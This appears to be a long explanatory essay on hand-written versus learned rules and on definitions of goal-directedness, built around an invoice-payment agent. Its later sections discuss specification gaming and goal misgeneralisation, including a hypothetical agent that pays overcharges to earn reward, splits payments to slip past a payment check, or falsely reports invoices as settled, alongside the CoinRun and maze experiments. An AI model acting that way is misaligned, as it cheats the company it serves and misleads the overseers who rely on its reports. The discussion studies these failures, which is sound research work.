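In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. The match doesn't isolate the effect of learning, because the two programs also used different search methods and hardware. Stockfish's later history is a better comparison. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the program's documentation, puts the handcrafted evaluation about 250 Elo rating points below its neural replacement. With that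 gap, the stronger side should score about 81% of the points. Stockfish dropped the handcrafted evaluation altogether in version 16.1.

According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning in games, no scientist found heuristics (rules of thumb) that worked well for the board game Go, so programs had to learn from recorded games or from self-play.

### A network turned into a decision tree

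A rule learned from data can resemble one written by a person. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama trained neural networks to play simple games and then copied their behaviour into decision trees. A decision tree is a series of branching tests, such as "is the ball to the left of the paddle?", and looks much like a script.

Their method, VIPER, first lets the network play and records its action in each situation. It then trains a tree to imitate those actions, lets the tree play, records what the network would have done in the situations that the tree reaches, and trains a new tree on all the records. After many rounds it keeps the best tree. VIPER also gives more weight to situations where a mistake is expensive:

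weight(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *V*(*s*) is the future reward if the network plays on from situation *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the future reward if the player first takes action *a*. The weight is high when the worst available action would lose a lot of reward. For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score. An older method that did not account for how much reward a mistake would lose needed 7,967 nodes.

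On a simplified Pong with a wall instead of an opponent, a decision tree of just 31 nodes also played perfectly in tests. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that it could never lose. The tree and the ball's motion both follow simple linear rules, so the researchers could express "the ball always comes back up" as a set of inequalities and have a solver search for an exception. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The researchers added one node by hand to correct the bad move, ran the solver again, and proved that the repaired tree never loses from the starting positions they had specified. Each run took under five seconds.

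The original network didn't make this mistake, but Bastani and colleagues note that they couldn't tell whether it made others. The tree and the network both came from training, so it was the tree's form that made the proof possible. But because the tree was learned, nobody had written the faulty move and nobody knew to look for it.

A decision tree becomes harder for people to follow as it grows. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can list the tests that lead to an action in a VIPER tree, but people can't work through a deep tree themselves. Bastani and colleagues needed a tree with 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and the tree still scored slightly below the network.

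### Can people inspect written rules?

Many people prefer written rules because they are easier to inspect than large networks. A person can read "flag invoices above $5,000" and know what it will do to any invoice before it runs. Nobody can do that with a list of several billion numbers, so testers have to rely on samples. Some learned rules can also be inspected. People can read the learned threshold of $5,750, and a solver could check the repaired Pong tree.

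Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, objected that people also lose their understanding of large programs they write. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he contrasted programs based on an explicit theory with the "enormous patchworks of programming techniques" that governments and armies also relied on. If a user disputes an answer from a bug-free algebra program, the user must be disagreeing with the mathematics. Teams had built up the patchworks until they worked, with no theory against which anyone could check a result.

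Weizenbaum developed his criticism in the 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In *Science and the Compulsive Programmer*, a text from that book, he accepts that programs "compliantly obey their laws" but denies that people therefore understand them. In a passage quoted in Natalie's blog post, he rejects the belief that people can program only what they thoroughly understand, since programming is usually experimental. The University of St Andrews' lecture *What computers shouldn't do* illustrates his view with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Someone may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. Rosenberg's thesis *Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (1980), which Weizenbaum supervised, argued that the less people can understand a system, the more they have to take it on trust.

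One reply is that every line of even a badly patched script has a stated meaning. If the script holds a payment, a programmer can trace the hold to a particular line, and that line will refer to something like a total or a supplier's number. A programmer can trace a network's arithmetic just as exactly and find that it multiplied some value by 0.037, but no one specified what that value has to do with invoices.

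This reply works well for single decisions, but less well for the reasons behind a rule. The rule "Flag invoices above $5,000" doesn't include the reason for the limit. MYCIN's rules had the same gap. "Major Lessons from This Work" notes that they made no general distinction between a causal link (streptomycin can cause deafness) and a chance association (more left-handed patients at one hospital had a certain infection). "The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System" argues that such rules can be justified only by underlying medical knowledge that the rules leave out.

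Even when people can read every rule in a system, they may struggle to predict how the whole system will behave. XCON, an expert system that the computer maker DEC used to configure its customers' machines, had 6,200 rules after seven years, and about half of them changed every year. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly hard to change. Its maintainers could read any rule, but they also had to predict what a new rule would do among 6,200 others.

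Weizenbaum was right that people don't necessarily understand a program just because people wrote it. But a company that has to tell a supplier why it held a particular payment is much better off with even a poor script than with a good neural network.

### What researchers can read from a network

This advantage would shrink if researchers could translate a network's numbers into statements about invoices. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability attempt this. They look for the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, then test a suspected computation by changing it and observing how the output changes.

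*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds the strongest results in small, well-defined behaviours. For example, a component called an induction head continues repeated patterns. If a text contains "invoice 4471" and later "invoice" again, the induction head raises the probability that "4471" comes next. Researchers have also worked out how a small language model completes sentences like "After Mary and John had lunch, John thanked ...". Some components detect that "John" appears twice, others suppress the repeated name, and a third group copies "Mary" to the output.

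People can also learn concepts that researchers extract from a trained system. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found chess concepts inside AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond existing human knowledge. Four top grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and became better at solving similar positions.

Larger models are harder to understand. Newer methods trace computations in them, and some researchers report signs of planning, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes serious limits. Researchers may find one way a network produces an answer and miss others that produce the same answer. The work becomes much slower when a behaviour unfolds over a long text. Even confirming a mechanism doesn't reliably let researchers control the behaviour.

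The results can also be ambiguous. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few "features", which people then try to label. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that the same activity can be divided into features in more than one way. A researcher who finds a "suspicious invoice" feature has therefore found one of several workable descriptions, much as the learning program found one of several workable thresholds. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description, and that it has mostly studied which mechanisms networks learn rather than why they form.

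These methods also differ from reading a script because researchers usually have to observe the network while it runs. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) studies the harder task of working from the parameters alone, which it compares to reading a program. Researchers can currently explain some parts of some networks, but they can't give an accountant a full list of the conditions under which a large model will approve a payment.

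### How the two kinds of rule fail

Suppose a supplier starts writing its totals in the European style, as 1.800,00 instead of 1,800.00. A script that expects the American style may halt with an error. A carelessly written one may drop the comma, read the total as 1.8, and pay $1.80, then repeat the mistake on every bill from that supplier. Somebody will probably notice an error this absurd and regular. Once a programmer has found the cause, the company can list every invoice it affected.

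A reader trained on many layouts will probably handle the new style, which is a good reason to use one. But its mistakes tend to look more plausible. On an unusual invoice, it might return the subtotal before tax instead of the total, which is a believable amount in the right format. The four comparisons won't catch this error because they only check that the supplier hasn't billed too much. When someone does notice, the misread invoices may have no identifiable feature in common, so the company may have to recheck every invoice. Retraining could correct these errors but introduce new ones.

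These are only tendencies. The payroll script with a wrong rate could make believable payments for months. A trained reader can attach a confidence score to each answer, so that code sends the doubtful ones to a clerk. But the score is also learned, and it may be high for a wrong answer.

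## What it means for a system to be goal-directed

A hand-written chess program searches for ways to win, while a learned spam filter only scores messages, so goal-directedness needs a definition that doesn't depend on learning. Some researchers define it by how a system corrects its errors. Others ask whether describing the system as having goals helps people predict it, or whether it would have acted differently if the world had been different. These definitions classify some ordinary machines differently, including thermostats and payment scripts.

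### Purpose as feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) gives an influential early definition of purposeful behaviour. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The essay considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. It calls behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

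Rosenblueth and colleagues argue that only some machines are purposeful in this sense. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but its owner can also fire it at random. A torpedo that steers itself towards a ship is purposeful because seeking the target is part of how it works.

Such a torpedo uses negative feedback, which means that the remaining error controls what it does next. Write *g* for the goal and *x*ₜ for the system's state at time *t*, and suppose that each step corrects the error by a factor *k*:

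*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *k*(*g* − *x*ₜ)

The new error is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* = 0.5, the error halves at every step. With *k* = 2.5, it changes sign and grows by half each time, so the torpedo swings ever wider and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compare these swings to those of a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes harder as it brings a glass of water towards the mouth.

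"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that all purposeful behaviour needs negative feedback, but it also describes purposeful behaviour without it. A snake strikes at a frog so fast that no signal from the frog can correct the movement once it has begun. The two claims are consistent if the snake needs signals from the goal only at some point, such as just before it strikes. Version A of the invoice system, the script with fixed rules, is more like the snake than the torpedo. It reads an invoice, pays or doesn't pay, and receives no signal about whether the payment was right.

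Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under feedback control. Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to let a future event cause a present one. Feedback avoids this problem because the system responds to its present error, as a homing torpedo does when it corrects its current deviation from the target. A machine can therefore be both purposeful and fully deterministic.

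Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to almost every step of the essay he was criticising. That essay defines behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings, so a motionless rock "behaves" if things around it move. It also doesn't define "correlation", and in the ordinary sense two objects are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, a condition almost any outcome would meet. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A torpedo's run ends with a hit, an explosion and the destruction of the torpedo, and an observer may call the hit the goal only because they know what navies want.

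In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. Wimsatt later observed, in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, that Taylor and other critics had mainly attacked the decision to treat objects as black boxes. An engineer allowed to open the torpedo can answer part of Taylor's objection by showing that the steering circuit measures the direction of the ship but not how close the torpedo is to destroying itself.

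Examining a system's internal workings doesn't solve the problem of goals that don't exist. Suppose version D, the LLM agent, searches for a contract that nobody ever signed. Since no contract exists to send it signals, an account of the search needs something in the system that stands for the contract, or at least an observer who finds it useful to describe the system that way. Taylor's own account of purpose relied on beliefs and desires, though he used "belief" loosely enough to say that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair.

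### Goals as useful predictions

The philosopher Daniel Dennett kept the concepts of belief and desire but defined them by their use in prediction. An observer can predict a system's behavior from its physics (the physical stance), from what its designers built it to do (the design stance), or from what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do (the intentional stance). Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well.

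Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. We could say that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground, but this doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. A game-playing computer is much simpler to describe by its goal. They add AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well even without searching ahead. Its mechanical description is a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but an observer can predict much of its play from its goal of winning.

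The computer scientist McCarthy (1979) took a similar position in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He wrote that ascribing a belief or a want to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. It can help even someone who has a program's complete listing, because they may be unable to observe the program's current state, and simulating the program and its surroundings may be a billion times too slow.

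McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that this was partly a provocation, since people can understand a thermostat well without ascribing beliefs to it. But he saw some benefit in describing thermostats as a class this way, because the same description fits all of them even though they measure temperature differently.

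He gives a more practical example from his own house. It was too hot upstairs, and he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" it was cold or the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. Neither thermostat was wrong. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water but "couldn't" because a valve was stuck. Describing the system this way helped him list the possible faults before he knew anything about the wiring.

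Many critics thought this counted far too many things as goal-directed. John Searle, in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), mocks McCarthy's claim that a machine as simple as a thermostat has beliefs. If a system has goals whenever an observer finds it useful to say so, even a filing cabinet could have them.

McCarthy's partial answer was to prefer, among the ascriptions that explain a machine's behaviour, the one with the fewest beliefs. A stone never changes or acts, so explaining it requires no beliefs, and the same is true of the filing cabinet. Complexity alone doesn't justify ascribing beliefs or goals either, since McCarthy found it hard to ascribe them to a car.

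A thermostat still qualifies, though barely, and whether a system qualifies can depend on the observer. A programmer who has read version A's four comparisons can predict every payment from them, while a clerk who has never seen the code may do better by assuming that "it pays only what we owe". Dennett thought that such patterns were real even if some observers didn't need them. He imagined Martians who could predict people from physics alone, and argued that they would miss something true about human behaviour. His argument works well for people, whose behaviour shows the same pattern across countless situations, but it is much weaker for a script that only ever does two things.

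### Comparing an agent with a device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a *device* by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an *agent* by the outcome it tries to achieve. Each description gives a probability to the behaviour that someone has observed. Let *M*_device be the average of these probabilities over all the device descriptions, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand, and let *M*_agent be the same average over the agent descriptions. If the two kinds start out equally likely, then

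P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_agent / (*M*_agent + *M*_device)

They tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description gave the triangle one balloon as its goal and allowed for some bad moves. In the device descriptions, the triangle's next move depended only on its previous move and whatever was directly in front of it. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules.

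When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent descriptions by about 940 to 1. The odds also favored them when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a device would rarely have got there by accident. The odds strongly favored the device descriptions when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls.

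Orseau and colleagues argue that a simple reaction, "turn right when there is a wall in front", explains the wall-following triangle's path without the assumption, which an observer might make, that it "wants to avoid walls". But their test never compared that reaction with a goal of avoiding walls, because all four candidate goals were balloons.

The same difficulty appears in a calculation small enough to do by hand. Suppose a machine turns left or right towards a target that somebody places at random on one side or the other, and it turns the right way 10 times out of 10. The hypothesis "it seeks the target and is 95% reliable" gives this result a probability of

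0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

and the hypothesis "it turns at random" gives it

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098

The odds are about 613 to 1 in favour of the goal. But suppose the target gives off a signal, such as a light. A device that follows the rule "turn towards the signal" with the same 95% reliability also gives the ten turns a probability of 0.60. The odds between the goal and this rule are therefore 1 to 1, and further trials of the same kind won't change them. If the device side is an equal mixture of the random rule and the signal rule, the formula gives an agent probability of about two-thirds. That number depends only on how the mixture divides its weight, because the signal rule would produce the same behaviour as the goal.

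To avoid choosing the hypotheses by hand, Orseau and colleagues consider admitting every possible computer program, with a weight of 2⁻ˡ for a program *l* bits long, so that simpler programs count more. But one such program is an interpreter that can run any agent description. Every agent is therefore also a device whose description is longer by at most a fixed amount, which limits how strongly the evidence can favour "agent". They also consider giving less weight to programs that take longer to run. Almost anything may then look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't counted, so they suggest a penalty for agents to compensate.

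They call the result a subjective probability that depends on what the observer already knows. For the target-seeking machine, a new experiment would be more informative than a better weighting. Someone could put the light on one side and the target on the other, or swap the wires so that "left" turns the machine right.

### Whether the system would have adapted

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use experiments of this second kind to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would have followed a different policy if its actions had affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

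Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy. The mouse moves the way it chooses with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that *p* falls to 0.25. Choosing right gives only 0.30, and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will start to choose left. A mouse that simply goes right will carry on.

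A changed policy alone doesn't show that a system is goal-directed, because heat can also change how a machine runs. Kenton and colleagues therefore check whether the system still responds to the altered world when its actions no longer affect anything. If it does, it wasn't responding in order to bring about a result. A similar check separates goals from means. Suppose an experimenter decides whether the mouse gets the cheese, regardless of where it stands. The mouse then has no reason to respond to how slippery the ice is, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

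Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behavior if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone doesn't meet this definition. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. The same reasoning applies to trained systems. Once its parameters are frozen, a reinforcement learning policy generally won't adapt to a world in which its actions have new effects. But training in that world would have produced a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues consider the training process the agent.

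Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. It also means that whether a system counts as an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary. Version A and its programmers together count as an agent, because the programmers would rewrite the comparisons if the company changed how it pays. By that standard, almost any useful tool is also an agent when combined with the people who maintain it.

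The frozen-policy argument is less convincing for version D. Suppose the payment tool used to take amounts in dollars and now takes them in cents. A script will pay one-hundredth of what the company owes until somebody edits it. A language model with frozen parameters can read the tool's new description and multiply by 100. Strictly, its policy hasn't changed, because the description is an input and the model would always have responded to it this way. But Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can tell them in ordinary language that their actions now have different effects, and the same reasoning should apply to version D.

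If handling a change without an edit is evidence that a system is goal-directed, it should count for some thermostats too. Many have a switch between heating and cooling, so they can control a cooler instead of a heater once the switch is set. That is the only change they can handle, and the designer foresaw it, so it makes sense to ask how many kinds of change a system can handle without an edit.

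Kenton and colleagues object that the agent-or-device comparison considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. They add that it works poorly when a system makes a single yes-or-no decision, because the behaviour is already too short for a goal to simplify. But their own method works only if someone can alter the system's world and let the system learn of the change. Their proof that the method identifies the right decisions and goals also assumes that an agent responds optimally to every altered world, which an error-prone agent like version D won't do.

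### A score in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or a no and requires a person to label beforehand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. Their own measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), gives a degree of goal-directedness. It measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

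The goal is a utility function *U*, which gives a number to each outcome. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action *d* in situation *s* is

π_β(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ_*d′* exp(β · E[*U* | *d′*, *s*])

where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility that follows from *d*. The number β stands for competence. At β = 0 the prediction is pure chance, and as β grows it concentrates on the best action. This formula assumes as little as possible about the system apart from how well it does. The score uses whichever β predicts the system's policy π best:

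MEG = max_β E_π[log π_β(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of available actions, so the second term subtracts what a random guess would achieve. When there are several decisions, the method adds up the terms.

With two options, equally distributed situations and base-2 logarithms, the score for a system that is right with probability *p* reduces to

MEG = 1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

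A system that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit. One that is right 90% of the time scores 1 − 0.137 − 0.332 ≈ 0.53 bits, one that is right 80% of the time scores 0.28, and one that guesses scores 0.

A system that is always wrong also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because a mouse that avoids the cheese every time isn't doing so by accident. They note that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

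In a small simulation, researchers scored the goal-directedness of programs that crossed a windy grid towards a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell towards zero as the researchers made the programs' moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal area, even though the programs still made the best possible moves, because many policies reach an easy goal and reaching it is therefore weak evidence of goal-directedness.

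The score measures only the strength of the evidence against randomness. The machine that turned towards its target ten times out of ten could score up to 10 bits, or odds of 1,024 to 1. The earlier figure of 613 to 1 is about 9.3 bits because the hypothesis allowed for some mistakes. But a device with the rule "turn towards the signal" would get exactly the same score.

Another weakness of the measure is that a system's score depends on the situations it meets. Suppose a script approves every invoice without checking it. If 90% of the invoices are correct, the script makes the right decision 90% of the time and scores about 0.53 bits for the goal "decide correctly". If only half were correct, it would score zero. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a score holds only for the range of situations in which it was measured, and that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores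 if they lead to different situations.

The choice of outcome matters as much. If the possible goals include "do exactly what this program does", every deterministic program is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes. They recommend using outcomes outside the system instead, and they hope the measure will help researchers track how goal-directed language models become. If the testers don't think of the right outcome, a system that pursues it very effectively may still score low.

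### Seven cases

The definitions are easier to compare on the same examples. Four of these need an introduction.

The digger wasp *Sphex* brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, and comes out to drag it inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres during the inspection, the wasp pulls it back to the entrance and repeats the inspection. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported that one wasp did this about forty times, but that others gave up the routine after a few rounds and took the cricket straight in. Philosophers often cite the story as proof that clever behaviour can be mindless, and tend to leave out the wasps that gave up the routine.

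A route planner searches a map for the quickest way to a destination. A minimax chess program considers each of its moves, assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply, and chooses the move whose worst result is best:

best move = argmax_*a* min_*b* *v*(position after *a* and *b*)

where *v* is its estimate of how good a position is.

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a table, which lists a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to that point. Nobody could build this machine, because even if each of twenty remarks could be any of only 1,000 sentences, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block used the example to argue that a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent speaker without being intelligent.

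Several of the works discuss the thermostat themselves. The other entries extend their definitions to new cases.

| Case | Does feedback guide it? | Do goals help people predict it? | Agent or device? | Would it adapt if its actions had new effects? | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Barely | Nearly a tie | No, but its designers would | High for room temperature |
| Digger wasp | Yes, when it fetches the cricket | Yes, until someone keeps moving the cricket | Agent in nature, device in the experiment | Some wasps, after a few rounds | High in nature, lower in the experiment |
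| Route planner | Yes, if it tracks the car | Yes | Agent | Yes, if the map shows the change | High for travel time |
| Minimax chess program | Yes, through the opponent's replies | Yes | Agent | Yes, if someone updates its rules of play | High for winning |
| Block's table | As for a person who gives the same replies | Yes | Agent | Only as far as its entries reach | As for a person who gives the same replies |
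| Version A (script) | No | Hardly, for anyone who has read it | Device | No, but its programmers would | Up to 1 bit for correct decisions |
| Version D (LLM agent) | Yes, through the results of its tool calls | Yes | Agent, if it usually succeeds | Often, if it learns of the change | About 0.53 bits if 90% correct |

The thermostat and version A both compare two numbers and then act, but they get different entries for feedback. When the thermostat turns on the heat, it changes the temperature it will measure next. Version A puts an invoice in a queue when it finds that a supplier has billed for 100 lamps and delivered 95. This does nothing to correct the discrepancy, and version A would keep queuing such invoices even if nobody ever opened the queue.

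In the last column, the script can score higher than the agent on routine invoices because it makes fewer mistakes and reliability raises the score. The order could reverse on unusual invoices. If a delivery note is missing, version A stops, while version D can ask the supplier for it. A fair comparison therefore needs a varied set of invoices and an outcome such as "the supplier receives the right amount" instead of "the invoice goes to the right place".

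Block's table is the hardest case for any definition based only on behaviour. If a person types that the payment tool now works in cents, the table returns a sensible answer that its makers prepared, so it even appears to adapt. One can reasonably say that its makers did all the goal-directed work in advance and that the table only stores the results. But observers couldn't learn this from the conversation. They would have to look inside the table or know how it was made. This is a small problem in practice because the table would be impossibly large. A real machine that handles far more situations than anyone could have listed must be working out at least some of its responses as it runs.

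MacDermott and colleagues expect that studying a network's internal workings could eventually show which outcomes it pursues, and do so more reliably than a behavioural test when circumstances change.

### Which scripts are goal-directed

The route planner and the chess program count as goal-directed, although people wrote every line of them. Each contains a description of an outcome and a model of what its actions lead to, and uses both to work out what to do. If a bridge closes and somebody updates the map, the planner finds another road without anyone having to write a rule for that bridge. If somebody reverses the sign of the chess program's scores, it will play to lose with the same skill.

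Version A isn't goal-directed. It contains four comparisons but no description of the result they are meant to protect, so it can't find another way to reach that result when the comparisons stop working. The purpose belongs to the company, and the script and the people who maintain it pursue it together. Versions B and C add trained parts, but the document reader and the fixed calls to a language model don't give the whole process another way to reach an outcome.

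The thermostat is a minimal case. It steers a room towards a set temperature, which its owner can change without rewiring it, but it has only one way to reach that temperature and cannot detect when that way has failed. Calling it goal-directed is harmless as long as nobody infers that it would look for another heater if the first one broke.

The same company could own a script that does count as goal-directed. Suppose a hand-written program chooses the date of each payment to minimize the total cost, given early-payment discounts, late-payment penalties and the money in the bank. When suppliers change their terms or the balance falls, the program finds a new schedule. Its goal is narrow and it can only choose dates, but it reaches the same outcome in different ways as circumstances change.

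A script with a list of fallbacks is harder to classify. A programmer might extend version A so that, after a failed match, it asks the supplier for a corrected invoice, waits five days, asks the warehouse for a recount, and then pays the undisputed part. This script can reach "settled" by several routes, but the programmer chose every route and their order, so it is a small version of Block's table. How goal-directed it is depends on how many unforeseen problems it can handle, and with four fixed steps it can handle very few.

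Stricter definitions would exclude most of these programs. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) draws on a 1995 account by Wooldridge and Jennings. Even their "weak" notion of agency requires a system to be autonomous, perceive its surroundings, interact with other agents and take the initiative. A route planner that waits for someone to enter a destination takes no initiative. Kenton and colleagues also mention a much more demanding proposal by Richard Ngo, which lists self-awareness, planning and flexibility among the marks of a goal-directed system. These are reasonable conditions for calling something an *agent*, but a program can pursue an outcome flexibly without meeting all of them.

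Version D meets the tests of feedback and prediction, and often the test of adaptation, so it is reasonable to call it goal-directed. Its goal is less clear. The company told it to settle invoices *correctly*, but on most invoices an agent whose goal was only to settle them would act the same way. The two goals therefore predict its behaviour equally well on those invoices, as with the target and the light that shone from it. To tell the goals apart, a tester needs invoices that the agent can settle only by paying the wrong amount.

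## Whether trained systems have goals that nobody wrote

Version D's behaviour on ordinary invoices doesn't show whether it aims to pay them correctly or merely to settle them. Version E's goal is even harder to determine, because its developers also rewarded it for every invoice it settled. A goal can be located in three places in such a system.

A goal can be a formula that a developer wrote, such as the total cost that the payment-date program minimises. Another kind of goal is an instruction in the prompt, such as "settle these invoices correctly", which the company can rewrite in a minute. A goal can also be a tendency that training formed. It exists only in the parameters, so people have to infer it from the system's behaviour or internal workings.

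Version E may have all three. Its reward is a written formula, but its developers use it only to adjust the parameters during training. The finished model doesn't need to calculate the reward, whereas the payment-date program calculates the cost of each schedule whenever it runs. After training, the prompt and the trained tendency determine what the model does.

### How the three can diverge

Suppose version E trains on 1,000 invoices, 50 of which contain overcharges, and earns one point for each invoice it settles. A policy that pays every invoice earns 1,000 points, while one that holds the 50 bad invoices earns 950. Training will push the parameters towards paying doubtful invoices, despite the prompt's instruction to settle invoices correctly.

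The developers could change the formula so that every wrong payment loses a point instead of earning one. Paying everything would then earn 950 − 50 = 900 points, fewer than the careful policy would earn. But if all 1,000 training invoices were free of errors, both policies would earn 1,000 points under either formula, so the reward would give the careful policy no advantage.

The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) names both problems. Specification gaming means optimising the stated measure while violating the spirit of the task, as when version E pays overcharges to earn points. Goal misgeneralisation means a policy achieves the intended objective in training but pursues a different one afterwards, as could happen with the repaired formula and the error-free invoices. The survey also warns that training on feedback may reward the appearance of correctness. For example, a clerk grading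 version E's reports could give high marks to a persuasive explanation of a wrong payment.

Developers can instead score each intermediate step with a process reward model. This can catch a faulty step before the final answer, but the evidence comes mainly from mathematics problems. It doesn't show that such a model would detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective through a long series of reasonable-looking steps.

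### Three readings and their predictions

There are at least three ways to interpret what training leaves in the parameters, and they differ most clearly on unfamiliar situations. Suppose the payment tool starts rejecting any payment above what the company owes, which never happened in training, and version E receives an inflated bill.

If training gave version E the goal of getting invoices settled, it should look for another way to settle them. It might split the invoice into two payments that each pass the check, or ask the supplier to relabel the extra charge.

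Version E might instead imitate agents in the text it learned from. Its behaviour should then depend on the kind of character the prompt suggests. With the same tools and reward history, it might query the bill if the prompt describes a careful accounts department, but take shortcuts if the prompt describes an office rushing to clear a backlog.

On the third reading, version E is a collection of habits that look goal-directed only in familiar settings. It should repeat whatever worked on similar-looking invoices. It might keep submitting the refused payment, or write "settled" in its report because its reports usually end that way.

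### Agents that ran past the coin

The best-known experiments on goal misgeneralisation used simple games, where researchers can control exactly which goals fit the training data. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

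The reward was correct throughout. Getting the coin and going right earned the same points in training, and the networks learned to go right. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reproduced the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents learned to reach coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the last 20% of the level. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) was trained only on levels with the coin at the right, but it also learned to go for the coin. It kept learning in the changed levels, where it received no information about rewards.

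The agent's behavior in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues is harder to explain as a habit than running right and jumping over things. They trained the agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of mazes with different layouts. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and found its way to the corner. No fixed sequence of turns would have worked in every maze, so the agent was reaching the same place by different routes, as it would if its goal were to reach the corner.

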